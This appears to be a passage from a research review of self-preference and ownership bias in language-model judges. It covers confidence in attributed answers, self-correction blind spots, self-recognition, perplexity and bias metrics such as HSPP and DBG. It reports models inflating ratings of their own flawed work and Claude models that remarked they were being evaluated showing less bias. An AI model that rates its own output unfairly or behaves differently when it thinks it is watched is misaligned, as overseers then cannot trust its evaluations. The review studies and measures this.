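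The lower ECE could come simply from a general cut in confidence, so the Brier score is a useful check. Since one of the four options is right, a constant confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. With the answers in the user's turn, the average Brier scores were 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for verbal grades. On average, then, the models' confidences after this change were only about as good as a constant 25%, or worse.

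The two Qwen3 models were an exception. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered their Brier scores for verbal grades from 0.48 and 0.49 to about 0.06. This is possible only if they gave right answers much higher grades than wrong ones, so a user could act on these confidences.

### Trust in one's own answer or distrust of the user's

The experiment measures the effect of crediting a model with an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted all four options, and a model would have chosen only one of them itself. They call the effect "ownership bias" and suggest that a model implicitly trusts whatever it has generated, but the models had not generated most of these answers.

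The gap could also arise because crediting the user with an answer lowers the model's confidence in it. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 90% chance of being correct when the answer appears in its own turn and 70% when it appears in the user's. If it would give 70% with no author named, crediting the model raises its confidence, but if it would give 90%, crediting the user lowers it.

Total confidence across the four options should be 100%, but depending on the method, it averaged between 198% and 315% in the assistant's turn and between 135% and 243% in the user's. The models were too confident even in users' answers, which is some evidence that they were not too suspicious of users overall. Similarly, in one large group of wrong answers, confidence was correctly close to 0 when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it was in the assistant's turn.

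Neither result rules out that models trust an answer less when it comes from a user. A model might tend to accept any answer it is shown, but somewhat less so when a user supplies it. The plain-text results are consistent with this. If plain text counts as neutral, between two thirds and five sixths of the difference in ECE comes from better calibration when the answer is in the user's turn, and the rest comes from worse calibration when it is in the assistant's turn. Plain text is an imperfect baseline, however, because post-trained models rarely receive text in that form.

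Besides the position of the answer, the prompts also differed in wording ("your answer" or "the answer") and format (three turns or a single message). The researchers do rule out sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, as the main influence, because it would have made the models more confident in users' answers.

### Hiding a model's earlier answer

A better baseline is a condition in which the model sees no earlier answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used one to study how models change their minds. Google's Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The model then saw each question again and gave a final answer. In some trials it could see its first answer, while in others the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx".

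The second prompt also described another model's advice, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was hidden. It stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the two answer letters, after temperature scaling.

When both the first answer and the advice were hidden, Gemma's average confidence in its first choice barely changed. When it could see its first answer, its confidence rose by about 21 percentage points, although the answer gave it no new information. It never switched answers in that condition, but it did in roughly 12% of trials when the first answer was hidden. Neither condition included a user's answer, so distrust of users cannot explain the rise.

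The model gave too much weight to contrary advice as well. If a model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to:

0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 63%

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.6 times as much as this calculation requires, while supporting advice raised it by about the right amount. Unless its initial confidence was above 77%, Gemma usually switched to the answer of an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, so it did not generally distrust answers from others.

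These two errors have opposite effects. Contrary advice changed Gemma's answer in 85.0% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% when it was visible. A user may therefore find the same model stubborn or easily swayed, depending on what is in the conversation.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested other explanations for the effect of a visible answer:

- Gemma might simply copy the earlier answer. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. It changed the planted answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when it saw its real answer, so it was not merely copying.
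- Text in the prompt might outweigh facts stored in the model. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that all the information was in one place. The effect was about as large as before.
- Any visible answer might have the same effect, whoever gave it. When the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed its mind in 33.2% of trials with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is no significant difference.

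The last result is the strongest evidence in the study that authorship matters. The researchers also found the bias towards visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, but most of the detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which covers 19 models, also found that models may evaluate options in ways that support their earlier choices.

### Correcting an error in either turn

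Attribution may also affect whether a model corrects a mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same errors in the user's turn and in the assistant's. The simplest were on the level of "1 + 1 = 3", and others were flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions. He defined a model's "blind spot" as:

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the assistant's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's turn)

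A model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's turn and 28% in its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its correction rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning stage. Missing knowledge does not explain this gap, since the models could correct many of the same errors when a user made them.

However, the model's task differs between the two conditions. In one, the model replies to a user who has written a wrong answer. In the other, it continues its own unfinished turn, and after "The answer is 3" the most natural continuation is often to stop. The model may therefore leave an error uncorrected without being confident in it. Tsui limits his claim to the text's role in the conversation, because his design cannot separate authorship from position.

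His other results suggest that models fail to correct their own errors because they have seen few examples of self-correction. In the ordinary post-training datasets he examined, the typical response contained no correction words such as "wait" or "hold on". Responses in datasets for reasoning models often contained dozens of them, and reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. For DeepSeek-V3, it raised the share of correct final answers from 57% to 90%, almost the same as for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

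Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of these examples were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of checking rather than new mathematical facts.

Tsui also steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by changing their internal activity. He averaged the difference in activity between errors in the model's own turn and the same errors in the user's turn, then subtracted this average while the models processed errors in their own turn. Both models corrected more errors, up to a certain steering strength, which shows that their internal record of whose turn it is affects correction. Adding "Wait" hardly changed activity along the steering direction, so it must work in another way.

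Experiments with planted errors exaggerate how much attribution matters in practice. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When he presented these as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct the rest, in which case changing the apparent author would not help.

### Stated authorship and real authorship

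In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) separately varied whether the prompt explicitly credited the model with a text, whether it did so implicitly by placing the text in the assistant's turn, and whether the model had actually written it. They mainly used patches, which are short pieces of code meant to fix a bug. Models rated each patch out of ten, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked.

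Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. When the patch was in the user's turn, the model's average security-risk rating typically differed by no more than half a point between prompts that named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Moving the patch to the assistant's turn had a much larger effect, especially if the model had actually written it.

The higher ratings went mainly to patches that did not work. When GPT-5's own patches appeared in the user's turn, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when the prompt format presented them as Claude's own.

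Moving code by other models from the user's turn to the assistant's turn often did not raise its ratings. If models always rated text in the user's turn more harshly, the move should have helped any text equally. Khullar and colleagues infer that the models somehow recognise their own work. Crediting models with someone else's text did not reliably make them lenient either. In a test with essays that the models had not written, seven of ten rated an essay as more harmful, on average, when the prompt format presented it as theirs.

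This seems to conflict with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found higher confidence in answers that the models had mostly not chosen. The difference may come from the material used. An answer such as "B" doesn't show who wrote it, so a model has only its position to go by, while a patch has a style and an approach that may match the model's own. Nobody has tested this explanation by using both kinds of material in one experiment with the same models.

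The finding that stated authorship matters little is compatible with the change-of-mind experiments, where attributing an answer to another model removed an existing effect. Khullar and colleagues instead tried to create an effect by telling a model that it had written the text in the user's turn, and mostly failed.

Statements about identity have more influence when models compare named systems. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models linked their own names with favourable words in word-association tasks. The preference vanished when the researchers queried the models through APIs, where the models often did not recognise themselves. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favoured the assigned identity. This result does not contradict the one for code, because associating a name with favourable words differs from being confident that an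 answer is correct.

### Developers' tests with labelled options

Anthropic has tested its models for what it calls self-preferential bias, the tendency to favour themselves when they are supposed to judge neutrally. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the test in the company's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sees several items, one of them labelled as its own work, and picks the best. The score is the change in how often it picks an item when the label is present, so choosing an item because it is better does not count as bias. Of the four Claude models tested, Sonnet 4.5 had the least bias.

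Gupta and colleagues obtained the same ranking with Bloom, a tool in which one model writes test scenarios, runs them and scores the replies. A scenario might offer several equally good abstracts for a research paper and attribute one to the model under test. Bloom measures only how often a model favours itself and does not repeat each choice without labels, so its figures depend on the options being equally good. Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration. The order of the other three is much less certain because it changed with how much reasoning the researchers allowed the scoring model.

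Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned more, with the largest drop between the medium and high settings. With more reasoning, it more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry, but it did not spread its choices more evenly among the options. Declining is sensible, but it depends on the entry being labeled as the model's own. Newer Claude models also often remarked in Bloom's tests that they were probably being evaluated, and runs with such remarks tended to show less bias. The scores may therefore understate the models' bias in ordinary use.

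Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes a self-preference test. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that part of the card, Claude models rated transcripts out of ten with and without being told that Claude had written them. The label raised ratings by less than 0.2 points for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 showed a measurable bias, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between. A judge that ignores such a label may still favour its own text because it recognises the style or repeats the mistake it made when writing the answer.

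## The first experiments in which models judged their own output

Most early studies of self-preference did not tell the judge which model had written each answer, so a judge could favour its own work only because of something in the text. Researchers looked for judges that rated their own output higher than people did, but disagreed about what caused the higher ratings.

### Win rates that differed from human votes

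In 2023 Zheng and colleagues tested for self-preference with MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Six models answered the questions, and GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. The researchers calculated how often each model won according to each judge, leaving out ties. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge.

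The researchers used "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, for a model's possible tendency to favour its own answers, but did not claim to have found it. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 favoured some other models as well as themselves, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited. A controlled test would have required rewriting the same answer in another model's style, and the researchers saw no easy way to do this without changing the answer's quality.

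Later comparisons with human votes found small effects in the same direction. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-bench votes and reported that GPT-4 slightly preferred its own answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, found that GPT-4 Turbo ranked GPT models slightly higher than human voters did, and Claude models lower. These gaps don't show whether authorship mattered, because GPT-4's preferences may differ from people's in ways that happen to favor GPT models.

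### Recognising one's own summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM news articles and summaries of three or four short lines for 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Both collections also include summaries written by people.

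A judge saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person. One prompt asked which summary it preferred, and a separate prompt tested self-recognition by asking which it had written. Each score is the average probability the judge gave its own summary over both orders in which the two were shown, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
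| Recognition, XSUM | 0.672 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Recognition, CNN | 0.747 | 0.481 | 0.505 |
| Preference, XSUM | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| Preference, CNN | 0.912 | 0.431 | 0.505 |

Only GPT-4 did clearly better than chance on both collections. Llama changed its choice in 89% of cases when the order of the summaries changed, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4, so Llama's scores near 0.5 mostly reflect position bias. All three models distinguished their own summaries most easily from those written by people, and they also preferred their own most strongly in that comparison.

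Nobody had rated the quality of the summaries, so GPT-4's score of 0.912 could be deserved. Panickssery and colleagues offer indirect evidence that some of the preference was undeserved. The preference scores of any two models added up to more than 1, and they infer that both models must have preferred their own summary in some cases. But the sum can exceed 1 without any self-preference. If a good judge correctly gives its own better summaries 0.9 and a weak judge chooses by position, scoring 0.5, the sum is 1.4. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* later re-analysed this task with a control for quality and found no excess preference by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 for their own inferior summaries.

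### Training a model to recognise itself

To test for a causal link between self-recognition and self-preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles for training and the other 500 for testing. Training on XSUM raised GPT-3.5's recognition score on that dataset from 0.535 to 0.896 and its preference score from 0.582 to 0.898. On CNN articles, which it had not seen in training, recognition rose to 0.738 and preference to 0.75. Across the training runs, preference rose roughly linearly with recognition.

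The researchers tested two other explanations for the link between self-recognition and self-preference. The first was that fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries. In that case, judges should have preferred the new summaries to the old ones, but the average preference for the new ones was 0.46. The second was that fine-tuning of any kind raises both scores, which would mean the link has nothing to do with recognition. To test this, they trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These models showed the same linear relationship between the two scores.

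But those controls also suggest a simpler explanation for the correlation. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer of two CNN summaries, its recognition score on CNN fell to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188, although the training had taught it nothing about authorship. All the prompts have nearly the same layout and require a "1" or a "2" as the answer, so a model trained on one question may keep answering it when given another. A model trained to identify its own summaries would then also choose them when asked which it prefers, even if the training had not changed its preference.

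Before any training, GPT-3.5's confidence that it had written a summary was correlated with its confidence in preferring that summary. Across pairs of XSUM summaries, the rank correlation was 0.41, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Panickssery and colleagues present their results as initial evidence of a causal link, but acknowledge that their controls cannot prove one.

The Llama results add little. After one training run, Llama's preferences on the CNN dataset changed with the order of the two options in 99.7% of pairs. This limits the average score to about 0.75, but the paper reports 0.905.

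### Labels on the summaries

Panickssery and colleagues also named the source of each summary in the prompt, either correctly or with the two names swapped. On XSUM, the swap lowered GPT-4's preference for its own summary from 0.73 to 0.32 and GPT-3.5's from 0.61 to 0.46, so both favoured the summary labelled with their name. On CNN, GPT-4's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama's scores barely changed on either dataset. The labels were model names, so the reputation of the name "GPT-4" may have influenced GPT-4's choices.

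Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed both the names and the writing style. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, repeated this 30 times, and then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and sets labelled "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten models rated sets higher when the label was "your own selection".

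Without labels, the self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Each model still selected in a recognisable way, and a simple program could identify the model behind a set 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The judges either did not detect these patterns or did not give higher scores for them.

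Khullar and colleagues found that stated authorship hardly affected ratings of code. Story elements have no right answer, so an authorship label may affect their scores more.

### Doubts about self-recognition

Other researchers soon questioned whether models recognise their own text. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had models write "security questions" whose answers might reveal which model had written them, then asked each model to pick out its own answer. None of the ten models could do so consistently. They tended to pick the answer they judged best, and largely agreed on which models gave the best answers. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), only four of ten models ever named themselves as the author of a text, and accuracy was rarely better than chance. The models mostly attributed texts to the GPT and Claude families, which they associated with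 high quality.

When models do recognize their own text, they may be using superficial clues such as length. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) found that Llama 3 8B could distinguish its text from other models' text on three of four datasets. Making the texts equally long removed most or all of this ability, although the model could still distinguish its text from text written by people.

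Davidson and colleagues' finding suggests another explanation for GPT-4's scores on summaries. If models asked which text they wrote pick the better one, a model that writes good summaries will score well on both recognition and preference, even if neither causes the other.

### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers. They adapted a fairness standard called equal opportunity. Applied to lending, it requires a bank to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in every group. Here the groups are the judge's own answers and other models' answers:

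bias = agreement with users who preferred the judge's answer − agreement with users who preferred the other answer

GPT-4 had the highest bias score, 0.520. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers (1,852 of 1,960) but only 42.5% of the votes against them (118 of 278). In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list, while GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. The user and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

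The measure assumes that users' votes are correct, and mistaken votes can greatly inflate the bias score of a model that usually wins. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 90% of pairs and users pick the better answer 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 but only 50% of the votes against it, because half of those votes are mistakes. This unbiased judge would have a bias score of 0.49, almost as high as GPT-4's.

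Wataoka and colleagues then examined perplexity as a possible cause. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities, so "Sydney", whose mean was 0.77 in the earlier example, has a perplexity of 1.3.

Every judge the researchers could test had a lower average perplexity on its own answers than on others'. Most judges preferred answers with low perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. When the researchers compared answers with similar perplexity, four of the six judges chose their own about as often as other models'. The researchers conclude that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it, and that a judge's own text is usually the most familiar to it.

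However, the researchers could not run this test on GPT-4, the judge with by far the highest bias score, because OpenAI does not provide the necessary probabilities. They added newer Llama models, which also overrated predictable answers, but they had no human votes on these models' own answers. One of the original judges, oasst-pythia-12b, strongly preferred predictable text and found its own answers more predictable, but had a slightly negative bias score. Mistaken votes could partly explain this, since they lower the score of a model that usually loses and raise the score of one that usually wins.

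### Revisions that only the model thinks are better

A model's opinion of its work can also affect what it writes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied self-refinement, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. The model keeps a revision only if it rates the new version higher than the previous one. The researchers ran this process for ten rounds, mainly on translations into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error took off 1 point and each major error 5, to a minimum of −25. The researchers defined self-bias as the model's average score for its own work minus the true score.

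A graduate student rated a sample of the Yoruba translations. Over ten rounds of revision, GPT-4's self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points, Gemini's from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9. None of the models' translations had measurably improved, although they had become more fluent by an automatic measure.

One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. After two revisions, it still described non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes. The human rater's score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

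Some of this growth would happen without any favouritism. If a model's ratings contain random errors, a rule that keeps only higher-rated versions will tend to keep those the model has overrated. Xu and colleagues saw a similar rise when models chose the best of several translations by their own ratings. Llama 2 7B's self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one translation to 20.9 when it chose from 32. But selection cannot explain the 8 to 20 points by which GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-3.5 overrated their translations before any revision.

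Those 8 to 20 points measure overconfidence rather than self-preference, because they do not include the models' ratings of anyone else's work. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4 and Gemini rated 100 translations by another system too low on average. After each model reworded the translations in its own style, their quality fell but the model's scores did not fall with it, so self-bias rose, as it did for GPT-3.5. This fits a preference for familiar text, but smoother wording might mislead any judge, and the researchers did not have the models rate one another's rewordings to check this.

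They also tried criticism from a program that had access to a correct translation. The program marked where the errors were but didn't supply the corrections, and the model's translations then improved from round to round. The models could therefore fix many errors that they had failed to notice.

### Three explanations and their predictions

By the end of 2024, researchers had two explanations for self-preference: judges recognise their own text, or they rate familiar text higher. A third is that a judge repeats the reasoning that led to its error. A reader described the basic idea in a comment on a forum post about the summary study, also titled *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. To grade an answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the results. Two runs of the same model agree more often than two different models, so the judge is more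 likely to mark its own answer as correct. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia when it answers will probably make the same mistake when it grades.

The explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Judge recognises itself | Judge likes familiar text | Judge repeats its error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model makes the same mistake | No favour, unless the judge takes the text for its own | Favour if the text is predictable | As much favour as for its own answer |
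| Someone rewords the judge's answer | Favour disappears | Favour shrinks as perplexity rises | Favour remains |
| Both answers are equally good | Judge prefers its own | Judge prefers its own if it is more predictable | No preference |

Pombal and colleagues tested the first two explanations in 2026 with nine open-weight judges. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed a failed criterion in its own answers by how often it did so in unrelated models' answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On coding problems, the ratio was 1.88 when the judge recognised its own answers and 0.72 when it did not. The difference was smaller on medical questions (1.01 and 0.78) and on tests of following instructions (1.16 and 1.09).

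The coding result is what we would expect if judges favored code they recognized as their own. But judges also tend to say they wrote text they consider good, so a judge that misses a bug might pass the code and say it wrote it because the code seems good.

Familiarity did not explain the coding result, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity. On the instruction tests, the ratio in that quarter was 0.94, so the judges did not favour their own answers over similarly predictable ones. Self-preference on coding problems also depended on answer length. Across all twelve judges in the study, the ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own answers and 5.32 for the longest. Pombal and colleagues think longer answers are harder to check, which would give a judge more chances to miss its own mistakes.

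Zheng and colleagues had already found that the answers being judged can mislead the judge. They gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with answers from two weaker models, and showed each pair of answers in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, including on a basic problem that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced this to 6 trials, but it often copied a mistake from the answers it was judging. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem without seeing the answers, then included its solution in the judging prompt, it failed in only 3 trials.

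The mistakes in that test came from other models, so a judge can be convinced by an error it did not make. Its own errors may be even harder to notice, since solving the problem again is likely to produce the same mistake. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that undeserved self-votes persisted especially on questions where the judge had done badly. This fits the shared-error explanation but is weak evidence for it, because when a question has one right answer, a judge can only cast an undeserved self-vote if its own answer is wrong.

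The three explanations can all be true of the same judge, but they have different implications for whether overconfidence and self-preference share a cause. A judge that repeats its own error is overconfident in the answer and prefers it for the same reason, whereas a judge that recognises its own style could favour an answer without being more confident that it is correct.

### Better models should prefer their own answers

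All these explanations depend on there being a bias, which a raw win rate cannot establish. If one model's answers are better than its rivals' in 80 of 100 comparisons and another's are better in only 30, and each model judges its own comparisons correctly, the first will pick its own answers 80 times and the second 30 times. Comparing these win rates would make the stronger model look biased.

Wataoka and colleagues also calculated a version of their score that ignores human votes. GPT-4 scored 0.749 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.191, but the researchers warn that these figures do not account for quality and are not evidence of unfair judging. In Chae and colleagues' test without labels, Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets of story elements an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79, the largest gap in its own favour among the ten judges. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's sets among the best.

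Raw win rates can also hide a bias. If a weak model's answers are better in only 10 of 100 comparisons but it picks them 30 times, at least 20 of those picks are wrong, yet its 30% win rate is still far below the strong model's 80%. To distinguish deserved wins from bias, researchers need a reference verdict for each comparison. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* takes these verdicts from questions with known answers, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes them from a panel of three other models.

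## Judging when the right verdict is known

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. According to the reference verdicts, its own answer is better on 70 of them. The judge votes for itself 80 times:

| | Votes for itself | Votes for the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 62 | 8 | 70 |
| The rival's answer is better | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

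The judge's net bias is 80 − 70, or 10 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* splits this figure into unearned credit, which is the 18 undeserved self-votes, and unrecognised merit, which is the 8 wins that the judge gave away:

net bias = (share of losses × undeserved self-vote rate) − (share of wins × rate of missed wins)

The judge voted for its own answer in 18 of the 30 comparisons that answer should have lost (60%) and failed to vote for it in 8 of the 70 it should have won (11.4%). The formula gives 0.30 × 0.60 − 0.70 × 0.114 = 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10.

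Net bias can hide errors because undeserved self-votes and missed wins cancel. A judge with 15 of each has a net bias of 0, although 30 of its 100 verdicts are wrong. Net bias can also make a judge that picks at random look self-preferring. Such a judge votes for itself on about 50 of 100 questions, so its net bias is about +20 if its answers are better on only 30, and about −20 if they are better on 70.

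The undeserved self-vote rate doesn't have the first problem, but it also needs a baseline, since the coin-tossing judge would score 50%.

### Mathematics, factual questions and code

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* uses questions whose answers a program can check. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 competition problems), MMLU (a sample of 1,000) and MBPP+ (short Python programs). Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

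The paper's main measure is the harmful self-preference propensity (HSPP), which is the undeserved self-vote rate on questions that the judge got wrong and its rival got right:

HSPP = votes for the judge's own wrong answer ÷ questions that only the rival got right

The researchers calculate this for each rival and average the seven results. They also report the share of a judge's self-votes that were deserved, counting only questions that exactly one of the two models got right. In the worked example, the HSPP would be 60% and the deserved share would be 62 ÷ 80, or 77.5%.

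| Judge | Test | Votes for itself | Deserved share | HSPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 55% | 97% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 53% | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MBPP+ | 31% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 38% | 97% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 58% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MBPP+ | 35% | 81% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 12% | 76% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 23% | 61% | 48% |
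| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP+ | 8% | 49% | 65% |

The two large models voted for themselves far more often than the small one, and those votes were usually correct. Across all eleven judges, the correlation between a model's accuracy on a test and its share of self-votes was between 0.77 and 0.82, and more accurate models also judged more accurately.

However, when a strong model was wrong, it often still preferred its own answer. HSPP generally rose with accuracy on MATH500 and MMLU, and the researchers interpret this as overconfidence, though they did not measure the judges' confidence. But on MATH500, Llama 3.3 70B had about the same HSPP as Llama 3.2 3B (34% and 33%), and on MBPP+ the 8B model had a higher HSPP than either large model in the table.

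The most striking figure, Qwen's average HSPP of 86% on MATH500, rests on few errors. The average gives all seven rivals equal weight. Qwen's HSPP was 100% against five of them, but these were weak models that seldom solved a problem Qwen had failed. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen's verdicts were 98.8% accurate, so Mistral can have solved at most six problems that Qwen failed. GPT-4o solved at least 15, and against it Qwen's HSPP was 53%.

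HSPP also depended heavily on which model wrote the right answer. On MMLU, Qwen's HSPP was 21% when GPT-4o wrote the right answer and 100% when Llama 3.2 1B did. A constant preference for its own text would not produce such a range. Qwen may have been choosing the better-argued answer, since a very small model that gets a hard question right has often guessed and may explain its choice badly.

The published HSPP figures also don't quite match their definition. Qwen2.5 3B voted for itself over GPT-4o on 1.2% of the MATH500 problems, which is six votes. Its reported HSPP against GPT-4o is 36.3%, which would require at least 29 such votes. The researchers may have calculated HSPP from verdicts in which the judge had to choose a winner. If so, some of the undeserved self-votes came from judges that would have called a tie if allowed.

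### Open-ended answers and the DBG score

Most of the work that developers give to model judges has no answer key. *Beyond the Surface* replaces the key with the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Its DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, is a net bias:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − panel's win rate for the same answers

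The researchers tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on 500 examples each of general instructions, questions about common misconceptions and German-to-English translation. On the general instructions, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave its own 50.0%. The panel gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points and Llama's was +4.5. Without the panel's verdicts as a reference, Qwen would have looked slightly more self-preferring than Llama.

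Larger models generally had scores closer to zero. In pairings with Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. In one comparison, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.6 points and the post-trained version scored 0.2, so post-training did not create the bias there.

Stronger models can also be more likely to vote for their own answers when those answers are wrong, because unearned credit depends on how many comparisons a model should lose as well as how often it votes for itself in them. A strong model that should lose 5 comparisons in 100 and votes for itself in 60% of those gains 3 points of unearned credit. A weak model that should lose 90 and votes for itself in 40% of those gains 36 points.

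The high scores of small models may also have little to do with self-preference. If the panel gave the 0.5B model 8% of the wins, a judge that tossed a coin would have a DBG score of 42, almost exactly the model's score. The researchers suggest that larger models judge more fairly and accurately, and greater accuracy alone could explain much of the trend.

Models trained to reason showed the bias too. Among three models built on Qwen2.5 32B, the ordinary assistant scored 2.6, a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 4.8, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 0.6. With only 500 examples, these differences could easily be due to chance. If a judge and the panel disagree on a fifth of the examples, the standard error of the judge's score is about two points.

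To check the panel, the researchers had people compare 100 pairs of answers from Llama 3.1 70B and 8B. The larger model's win rate was 66% according to the panel and 63% according to the people, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Two raters with those win rates would agree on 54% by chance. The panel is therefore better suited to estimating a win rate than to deciding whether a particular self-vote was deserved.

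### Separating leniency, family and quality

A judge that scores answers one at a time may simply be generous. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a regression to separate generosity from self-preference. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, which made 5,364 answers. Three trained people and all nine models then rated every answer for qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and correctness. In simplified form, the regression is:

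judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

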